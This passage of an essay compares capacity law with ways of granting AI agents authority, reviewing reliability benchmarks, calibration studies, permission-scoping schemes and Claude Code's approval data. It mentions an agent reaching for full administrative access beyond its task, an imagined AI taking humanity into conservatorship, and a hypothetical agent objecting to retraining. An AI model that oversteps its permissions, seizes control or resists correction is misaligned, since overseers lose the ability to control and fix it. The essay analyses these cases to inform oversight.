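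pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Multiplying 5/6 by itself to get the chance of four successes would give 48 per cent, but that shortcut tends to be too generous when there are only a few attempts to go on.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models.

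They also calculated a pass^4 for whole families by multiplying the pass^4 of the four prompts. This is the chance that sixteen attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed. The measure is so severe that a model that fails just one of 24 attempts, six at each prompt, scores 33 per cent for the family.

| Model | One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | All four succeed (pass^4) | All sixteen in a family succeed |
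|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right, but their average success rate fell to 85.8 per cent when every attempt across a family had to succeed. They failed at least once in about one family in seven. Yet models of this kind have helped produce computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether models will fail at it.

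Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right. Wording accounts for much of the first half. When one of the top twelve models had any failure in a family of four prompts, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three prompts wrong in 11 of 324. The researchers had checked that the variant was clear and its answer correct.

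The results also show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 beat its predecessor by 24 points on the family measure. Even a single version can perform very differently depending on how much reasoning its user allows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3 per cent at its low setting and 67.6 per cent at its highest. Someone who tested only the low setting would underestimate the model, just as an assessor could underestimate Ruth by not explaining the question a second time. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision.

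The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed on it, so failures are probably rarer on ordinary easy questions than on these prompts. They finished collecting prompts before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they did not pick most prompts to catch these models. But the tested models' answers did influence the final checks and which variants the researchers dropped.

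People made mistakes too. Four people tried each seed prompt without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only the prompts that at least three of them solved. On the remaining prompts, a single person was right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is below the top models' score on single attempts. Someone with that success rate who made sixteen independent attempts would get all sixteen right only about 21 per cent of the time. But the researchers didn't test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, and a person who has counted the mugs correctly once will probably do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that a high score on single attempts is weak evidence that a model will get the same easy task right every time, but it doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

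### Jobs that take hours

Larger jobs give a model more chances to go wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents, using tools and taking many steps without human help. Practising engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to real software. The typical request was 148 words long, and the engineer's own solution changed 471 lines of code. Each model tried each task five times, and a grading program gave partial credit.

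One model had no valid run on one task, which left 699 model-task pairs. The model earned full credit on every run in 26 of these pairs and no credit on any run in 14. Some of the other 659 pairs were also consistent, since a model can be consistently mediocre, earning, say, 40 per cent of the credit on all five runs. The 135 pairs in which the model earned full credit at least once are a better measure of inconsistency. The model earned full credit on all five runs in only 26 of them, about a fifth.

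Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores but differed in consistency. Opus earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks and in all five on 9, compared with 36 and 15 for Astra. Someone who can check several attempts might therefore prefer Opus, while someone who has to accept the first might prefer Astra. The two also had different strengths, with scores at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks.

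An average can hide inconsistency on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most erratic scores on individual tasks, but its overall score hardly changed when the researchers repeated the whole benchmark, because good and bad runs cancelled out across 100 tasks. An employer who saw only the overall scores would think it the most consistent of the seven systems.

The researchers selected these tasks because current models found them difficult, so the rarity of perfect records is weak evidence about routine programming. They also excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many of those runs would have been failures for someone who needed the software changed, so the models may be less dependable than the scores suggest.

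METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how reliably a model completes tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, not the time the model spends working. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Most of the tasks involve software, and all of them have results that a computer can check.

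Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. At around that time, the longest 80 per cent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. An employer who wanted the best model to succeed four times in five would therefore have had to give it much shorter jobs. Newer models have exceeded the range of the tests, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

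According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50 per cent success rate reflects both consistent differences between tasks and varying results on repeated attempts at the same task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who needs repeated success. If the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing every task, four attempts at one task would all succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If it always completed half the tasks and never completed the others, the figure would be 50 per cent. For METR's three groups, it is about 35 per cent, assuming that attempts at the mixed tasks succeed half the time. A list of permitted tasks could separate those GPT-5 always completed from those it never did, much as limited guardianship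 separates Ruth's decisions about meals from those about her shares, but the list could not make the mixed tasks dependable.

The horizons are rough figures even for software. Researchers estimate the human times from a small number of attempts, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would affect the estimated speed of progress much less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for models as tasks that take 30, so longer tasks are not always harder.

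Horizons also shorten when the work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's figures with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. A long horizon for programming is therefore little reason to trust a model with work that depends on judgement.

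### Weak spots that users cannot see

Uneven ability causes less trouble when people know where the weak spots are. Ruth's daughter, for example, knows to keep her mother away from the broker. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that the main difficulty with AI is that users lack this knowledge. They may know a model's average score, but they need to know how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

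Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are things it knows, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot, averaged over the walk, is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest.

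In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line and the model knows the right answers at randomly scattered points. Between two known points, at *a* and *b*, it has to estimate. The right answer wanders unpredictably from one point to the next, and the expected squared error at *x* is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long, 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long, and almost zero close to a known point. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), twice the result of assuming that every gap has the average length.

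Let *q* be the largest squared error at which using the model is still worthwhile. It is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who cannot see the gaps should use the model only if *q* is at least the expected squared error, 1/(3λ). If the average gap is 6 units, the expected squared error is 2, so a user who can tolerate only 1.5 should not use the model. If she could see the gaps, she could safely use the same model anywhere in a gap shorter than 6 units and near the ends of longer ones.

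Improving the model doesn't remove the problem. If its makers double the number of known points, the average gap halves, but the long gaps stay just as long relative to the others. Gans also shows that learning where a model is reliable can be slow, particularly when there are many kinds of task.

Gans's conclusion about improvement assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. A company that looked for the longest gaps and filled them would make its AI system more even as well as better, and Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment. His model also leaves out variation between attempts, because it has one fixed estimate for each task. It therefore explains why a change of wording matters better than it explains why the same prompt can succeed and then fail.

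*Humanity's First Exam* supports Gans's main point. People did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst, and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, where the models did best. A supervisor who relied on her own sense of what is easy would therefore check the wrong answers. Knowing that a model had answered a similar question correctly would not help her much either. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly if its failures on them were unrelated, and the actual figures for the top twelve models were only 2 to 8 points higher.

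Weak spots may still have a pattern that a specialist can find. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an artificial prediction game. Their average error was tiny, but they failed badly on some specially constructed sequences, and many of their mistakes involved totals close to the boundary between two categories. Tsiokos could find this pattern because he had designed the game and knew every correct answer, whereas nobody has a complete answer key for the requests people make of a chatbot.

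### Do failures give warning?

Carers could act on DN's order because they could see a meltdown coming. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a sign that an attempt is likely to fail, such as low confidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing a computing task before they started it. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. The other two, which are small enough to run on a home computer, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

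On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 per cent chance of success but failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 made the same prediction for that task and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81 per cent. Because the same stated confidence can be roughly right from one model and badly wrong from another, a user has to check each model's record before relying on its predictions.

Suvarna and colleagues also measured the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier of two benchmarks, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. A constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 or better. A constant forecast of GLM-5.2's true average, 73 per cent, would have scored slightly better than even GLM-5.2's own predictions, but it would have required having that figure in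 advance.

The models also had trouble recognising failure afterwards. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. In another test, the models had to pick the best of 32 attempts at each task. Random choice would have found a working solution 42 per cent of the time and perfect choice 85 per cent. GLM-5.2 found one 65 per cent of the time. A high pass@k is therefore much less useful to someone who has to rely on a model to find the good attempt.

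Stated confidence can be even less informative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on people's own devices. Its stated confidence averaged about 99 per cent. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence only 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This signal would not help a carer decide when to step in.

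A model's choice to answer or abstain may be a better guide to whether it is right than its stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes tests of four models on four sets of questions, in which the models could abstain after answering. In all sixteen combinations, they abstained more often when their answer had been wrong than when it had been right, even though their accuracy ranged from 7 to 94 per cent. Abstention is therefore a warning sign, but an imperfect one, since the models also withdrew some correct answers and kept some wrong ones.

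A developer can adjust how readily a model abstains, but a promised error rate can mean two different things. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system gives a wrong answer to any question from the share of its answers that are wrong. If a system receives 100 questions, answers 10 and gets 5 of those wrong, it has given a wrong answer to only 5 per cent of the questions, but half of the answers its users see are wrong. The paper also warns that an adjustment made on one set of questions comes with no comparable guarantee on another. Anyone who uses such figures to set a system's permissions needs to test it on the work it will do, and it may still behave differently after the test.

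Tentative language isn't a dependable sign of error either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the prompts they failed, against 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hesitant answer is more likely to be wrong.

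Users can also ask the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. This should catch many of the failures that come and go between attempts. It will often miss prompts that a model gets wrong every time, especially if the model repeats the same wrong answer. Asking a different company's model may help, but on the spatial-reasoning variant that 15 of the 18 models failed, a second opinion would often have been wrong too.

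## How is authority given to AI systems task by task?

People who can't tell which tasks an AI system will fail still have to decide what to let it do. They often call this decision "release", a word that covers several different steps. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the company can't get the copies back. A company can instead keep the weights and offer the model as a hosted service, as Anthropic does with Claude. It can then change the model, refuse some requests or close the service. Someone can also turn a model into an agent by giving it tools and credentials, such as a web browser or the password to an email account, and can grant or refuse each of these separately.

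Publishing a model's weights comes closest to all-or-nothing release. Someone who downloads the model can still deny it access to her bank account, but the developer no longer controls what access it gets.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates at the leading companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the most powerful models, and that staff are arguing about whether to reserve future ones for internal use. But using a model internally still gives it some authority. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Companies could keep the strongest models and offer outsiders products for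 particular fields, such as science or mathematics. This would divide access by subject, much as a limited guardianship order divides authority.

### Levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do. Suppose a user wants a report on how AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level she is the operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help when she wants it. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and research with the agent. As a consultant, she comments on its plan and findings while it does the work. As an approver, she steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something important. At the highest level she is an observer, who can read the agent's logs and switch it off but can't redirect it.

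These levels measure how much an agent does without its user, and a developer can set them separately from the agent's ability. For example, a very capable agent may have to ask its user before every step, while one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If the developer changed any of these, the certificate could become invalid and need renewal. This helps prevent a new model from inheriting trust that its predecessor earned. It does less about an unchanged agent that starts to do badly,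 because poor results don't trigger renewal.

A certificate for the approver level may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Feng and colleagues point out that if the user will click to approve a dangerous action, an agent that needs that click is about as risky as one that doesn't.

One proposed way to find an agent's level of autonomy is to test it first with no help, then add help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks alone, 85 per cent when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 95 per cent when she also gives advice. With a threshold of 65 per cent, the user can be an observer. At 80 per cent she has to be an approver, and at 90 per cent a consultant. However, the test does not distinguish an agent that needs help because it is weak from one that needs it because its developer built it to wait for permission.

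### Changing the required success rate

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy by the hardest class of task that an agent completes often enough without help. They measure difficulty by the number of distinct steps in a task. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks with *k* steps, and *H* is the rate the user requires, then

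autonomy = the largest *k* for which SR(*k*) ≥ *H*.

These invented figures show how much depends on *H*:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 93% | 86% | 78% | 64% | 45% |

A user who requires 60 per cent would let this agent do tasks of up to five steps alone. The limit falls to three steps if she requires 80 per cent, and to two at 90 per cent. At 99 per cent, she would not let it do any task alone. The agent is the same in each case, so its authority depends as much on her choice of *H* as on its ability.

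She can set *H* using the rule for deciding when to honour a patient's choice. This gives *H* = *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is now the value of a success and *c* is the loss from a failure. If she can easily check the work and discard the failures, *c* is small, and she can let the agent try much harder tasks.

When a task is too hard for an agent, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into smaller pieces. In their example, a user wants an agent to write a learning algorithm and requires 80 per cent success, but the agent falls short on the whole job. Splitting the job may not solve this, because pieces that each meet the standard may not meet it together. In the invented figures, the agent completes 86 per cent of three-step tasks, so if it does two of them in a row and the results are independent, both will succeed only about 74 per cent of the time. Ruth's ten purchases had the same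 flaw. Splitting a task works much better if somebody checks each piece before the agent starts the next.

The formula also assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. If an agent did well on five-step tasks but badly on three-step ones, the largest *k* would still be five, and a user who read this as "up to five steps" would give it the three-step tasks it does badly on. The classes are also rough, since a language model that Wang and colleagues asked to compare tasks from neighbouring classes judged the one with more steps to be more complex only 82.6 per cent of the time. Listing the kinds of task on which the agent has met the standard would be safer than naming a single maximum.

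### Permissions for one job

A level describes how closely someone supervises an agent, but not which files the agent may open or how much money it may spend. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design from Google DeepMind, would base those permissions on the job and the agent's record. The person or AI agent handing over the job would set them. An agent with a good enough record could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, sometimes with a person's approval as well. An agent with a poor record might have a spending cap and constant oversight.

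An agent that subcontracts part of a job may pass on only the permissions that part requires. Suppose a travel agent program can read its client's calendar and pay from her account. If it uses another program to find a hotel, it might give that program the dates of the trip but no access to the rest of the calendar or the account. An attacker who took over the hotel program would gain very little. Tomašev and colleagues add that some agents may be good at their work but poor at judging other agents, so an agent might need outside approval before passing anything on.

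Authority would end automatically if an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitor noticed suspicious behaviour, and every subcontractor further down the chain would lose its access too. Reputation is the weak point because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can build an excellent record by accepting only easy jobs. They suggest separate credentials for particular skills, which would help because a good record in booking hotels is little evidence that an agent can handle medical files.

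Companies often give an AI agent every permission that an employee in the same role might ever need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a narrower scheme, in which a small language model outside the agent reads the description of each task and predicts which permissions the task requires. The agent receives those permissions if they fall within its department's limits and don't form a forbidden combination, such as reading the company's database and emailing outsiders. Permissions don't carry over from one task to the next, so the agent can't misuse old ones.

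Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company, 500 to train the model and 100 to test it. Each of the fifteen permissions scored one, two or three points according to its danger, so an agent that held them all scored 31. Department limits alone reduced the average score to about 22. Adding the model's predictions reduced it to about 5, which is 84.4 per cent lower than the original 31.

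That figure overstates the system's success because it counts refusals of necessary permissions as well as unnecessary ones, so a system that refused everything would score 100 per cent. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed, so it would have had to ask a person or fail. Noyan had decided beforehand that, for the system to be usable, the agent should lack a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and at least 90 per cent of the permissions granted should be necessary. No version met both conditions.

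Many of the unnecessary grants came from how the company had divided its permissions. A single permission to read the database covered both harmless and sensitive records, and it accounted for a quarter of the excess. Noyan would split it by how sensitive the data is, as the court in CC's case separated strangers from people he knew. An attacker who can alter the task description can still make the model predict permissions for the wrong task.

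### Authority that shrinks and recovers

A permission can also become unsafe halfway through a job, even if the agent hasn't changed. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on whether the evidence for trusting it still applies. The person or organisation that the agent works for sets a maximum, and software works out the current limit within it from the evidence and a policy written in advance. A sound test result can still be a poor guide to how the agent will behave in today's conditions, much as an assessment of Ruth at breakfast is a poor guide to her capacity at nine at night.

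Shajari tried this on a simulated trading agent. The agent's maximum was $30,000 an order, but the policy let it place live orders of only up to $10,000. That permission was based on tests in normal markets. When the simulated market moved outside those conditions, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority. Changing the colour theme of the agent's dashboard did not affect its authority.

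The system also numbered each version of the agent's authority. If the limit fell while an order was waiting in a queue, the system rejected the order because its approval carried an old version number. Without a check like this, an agent could lose its authority and still complete a trade it had already queued.

In another test, a more tolerant policy used the same market evidence but let the agent place live orders of up to $5,000. Evidence can show that trading has become less predictable, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

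Shajari, the proposal's sole author, has tested it only in simulated trading. The tests show that the software follows its rules when told of a change in the market. They don't show that anyone would detect a real change in time, or that the agent would lose less money. Like DN's order, the scheme needs a clear sign that conditions have changed. Shajari also did not test whether the system could safely expand an agent's authority as the agent's record improved, or whether it could respond when the agent's own behaviour got worse.

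### Handing back the wheel

A self-driving car may drive itself only under certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise run a commercial self-driving service in parts of San Francisco. The cars could operate only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and in no more than light fog. Two years later a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about twenty feet. The department suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

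Limits on a self-driving car's hours, speed and streets work because the car or an inspector can check them. Similar limits are much harder to write for a chatbot, whose failures may depend on a small change of wording.

A self-driving car that reaches its limits has to stop safely or give control to someone else. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. When such a car signals the driver to take control and the driver doesn't respond, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop.

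Ten seconds may not be long enough for a driver to take back control. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. An earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Automation does the easy work and leaves people the hard moments, for which they are out of practice, so a driver who has been reading for half an hour gets the car back just when the road has become difficult.

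### What users allow

People who supervise AI agents have similar trouble staying alert. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* suggests that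 they let the agent proceed and stepped in when something looked unusual, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it.

Growing trust may not explain the whole increase. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's account, notes that users had to approve every action unless they changed the settings. Some users may have wanted the AI to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change them. People who reach 750 sessions may also do different work from people who stop after ten.

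Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A scheme that appears to grant authority one action at a time can therefore give an agent general freedom to act, without anyone having decided that the agent deserved it.

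Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more requests. A classifier, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

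The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the product. Even so, the gap is so large that real users would have to be several times as careful to match the classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers. The classifier tries to block actions that are destructive, impossible to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case, someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier stopped it when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

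If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. She is then in much the same position as the driver. She may be less tired of approving actions than someone who has already answered fifty requests, but she probably hasn't followed what the agent was doing, and the prompts have resumed because something has gone wrong.

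Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections must have been about taste, not danger. But plans come up less often and describe the whole job, so it is easier to see what the agent is trying to do. If a company's staff can't review everything, they might do best to review plans and the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

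## Do decision-specific grants suit AI systems better than all-or-nothing release?

A company that reviews its AI agent's plans but lets the agent do small jobs alone divides authority by decision, much as a court does for Ruth, but for different reasons. Ruth may decide about her flat because it is her home and she is able to make the decision, and she keeps that right even if her daughter would choose better. The agent's position is closer to that of Ruth's broker, who trades her shares only because somebody thinks he is good at it. He has no right to keep trading them, and whoever manages Ruth's money can replace him at any time.

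Most of the work companies give AI agents is like the broker's. The agents handle other people's refunds, software and calendars, so their authority should depend on how reliably they do the job and how much harm their mistakes could do. Capacity law is a closer comparison if an AI system has interests of its own. Its maker's decisions to retrain it, erase its memory or switch it off would then matter to it in something like the way the care home decision matters to Ruth.

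In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) separates moral status, which concerns what people owe to a being, from legal agency, which includes the power to make contracts and be sued. In most countries, animals can't make contracts even though they may have moral status. Companies can, despite having no welfare to protect. Similarly, an AI system could be excellent at bookkeeping without having any interests, or have interests and be bad at bookkeeping.

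Confusing reliability with capacity could also deprive people of their own rights. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an advanced AI that places the whole human race under a conservatorship, an American form of guardianship, on the grounds that it makes faster and more rational decisions than people do. The paper compares this to the case of the singer Britney Spears, who spent thirteen years under her father's conservatorship. If better decision-making justified such a takeover, anyone with a cleverer relative could lose the right to choose a home, which a functional test doesn't allow.

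### Capacity tests for machines

A few writers have applied capacity law to AI directly. *Mens ReAI?*, an essay about AI in court, uses two American tests. The first, for fitness to stand trial, requires defendants to be able to consult a lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding and to follow the proceedings. The essay doubts that a chatbot would pass, because its beliefs don't fit together well and its persona can drift within one conversation. The second test requires witnesses to be able to recall facts truthfully. A chatbot's fitness as a witness may depend on the task, since it might be fit to read back notes it had taken but not to give expert evidence.

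The essay's example of unreliability is a chatbot that, a week after the playwright Tom Stoppard died, insisted he was alive. Someone who had missed the news could make the same mistake, though most people would back down when told of his death.

*To Die, To Sleep No More* (Dent, 2026) is a short story with a legal commentary. In 2087, an AI called Lucy has to judge whether the surviving mind of a dead man can consent to the use of his data. Lucy finds that he has capacity and has refused, so nobody may analyse the files. The law in the story recognises some decisions by AI systems but not all. Lucy has authority over someone else's affairs, but nothing in the story suggests it could refuse an upgrade to itself.

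Whether an AI system could have affairs of its own is more contentious. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which draws on the philosopher John Rawls, argues that a system without feelings could still be autonomous, though it would need aims that it can "articulate, defend, and revise on reasonable grounds". The paper considers the objection that such a system merely produces and amends a description of a good life, and replies that sceptics must explain why the ability to articulate, defend and revise aims counts for less without feelings.

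That ability resembles what a functional test measures, but passing the test would prove less about a language model than about Ruth. Her assessors can assume that she has a life to run. A model has learned from many explanations that people have given for their choices, so it could produce a good explanation whether or not anything was at stake for it.

None of these writers uses the methods English judges developed for fluctuating capacity, so applying those methods to AI is an inference without legal authority. The judges checked each decision as it arose, described in advance the signs that would suspend a person's authority to decide, or withheld that authority over a continuing matter while giving weight to the person's wishes. Each method seems to suit a different kind of decision by an AI agent.

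### One agent, three decisions

Suppose a rail company has an AI agent that answers customers and maintains the booking website. The company has to decide whether the agent may refund a £20 ticket, change the live website's software, or have the final say on whether it is retrained.

For the first two decisions, the company can compare the agent with the employee who would otherwise do the work. The required success rate is again *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the value of the employee's time saved if the agent is right and *c* is the money lost if it is wrong. The table uses invented figures and assumes the agent is right 97 per cent of the time at both jobs.

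| Decision | Saving if right | Loss if wrong | Required success rate | Average result at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a £20 ticket | £5 | £20 | 80% | £4.25 gain |
| Change live software, slow to undo | £200 | £19,800 | 99% | £400 loss |
| Change live software, quick to undo | £200 | £800 | 80% | £170 gain |

Suppose the company handles 1,000 refunds and 10 slow-to-undo software changes a day. Giving the agent full freedom would gain £4,250 on the refunds and lose £4,000 on the software changes, for a net gain of £250. Keeping full control would gain the company nothing. Giving the agent authority over refunds only would gain £4,250, so dividing the authority would be better than both alternatives as long as it cost less than £4,000 a day to run. If engineers found a way to undo bad changes quickly, the agent could do both jobs for a gain of £5,950, and the company would have no reason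 to divide the authority.

The company can check each refund, which is how Mr Justice Cohen wanted carers to deal with CDM's diabetes. This is far more practical for refunds, because a simple program can look up whether the train ran before any money is paid, and a thousand checks a day would not humiliate anyone. An outcome test was objectionable for CDM's own choices, but it is right for refunds because the money is the company's and the company cares only whether the customer was owed it.

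For the software, the company could copy the order about DN, who could decide about his care "except when" he was having a meltdown. The agent might make routine changes except when an automatic test fails, the change affects payment records or the website is unusually busy. A separate program can detect all of these conditions, whereas the agent's own confidence would be a poor guide. But no such order was possible for AW because nobody could describe her bad moments clearly enough. There is likewise no warning when an agent fails because of a trivial change in wording, so the company has to rely on undoing the damage.

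The retraining is a different kind of decision. Suppose customers have discovered a phrase that makes the agent pay refunds without proof, and the company wants to train this fault out. The agent objects when an engineer asks it about the plan. Its 97 per cent record is irrelevant to the objection because that record concerns tickets and software.

The agent might do well on the four English abilities. It could explain what retraining changes, remember the facts during the conversation, compare the options and state a choice. But if the engineer worded the question differently for another copy, that copy might agree to the plan. English judges have treated people who can't express a stable preference as unable to communicate a decision, and the same reasoning would apply here.

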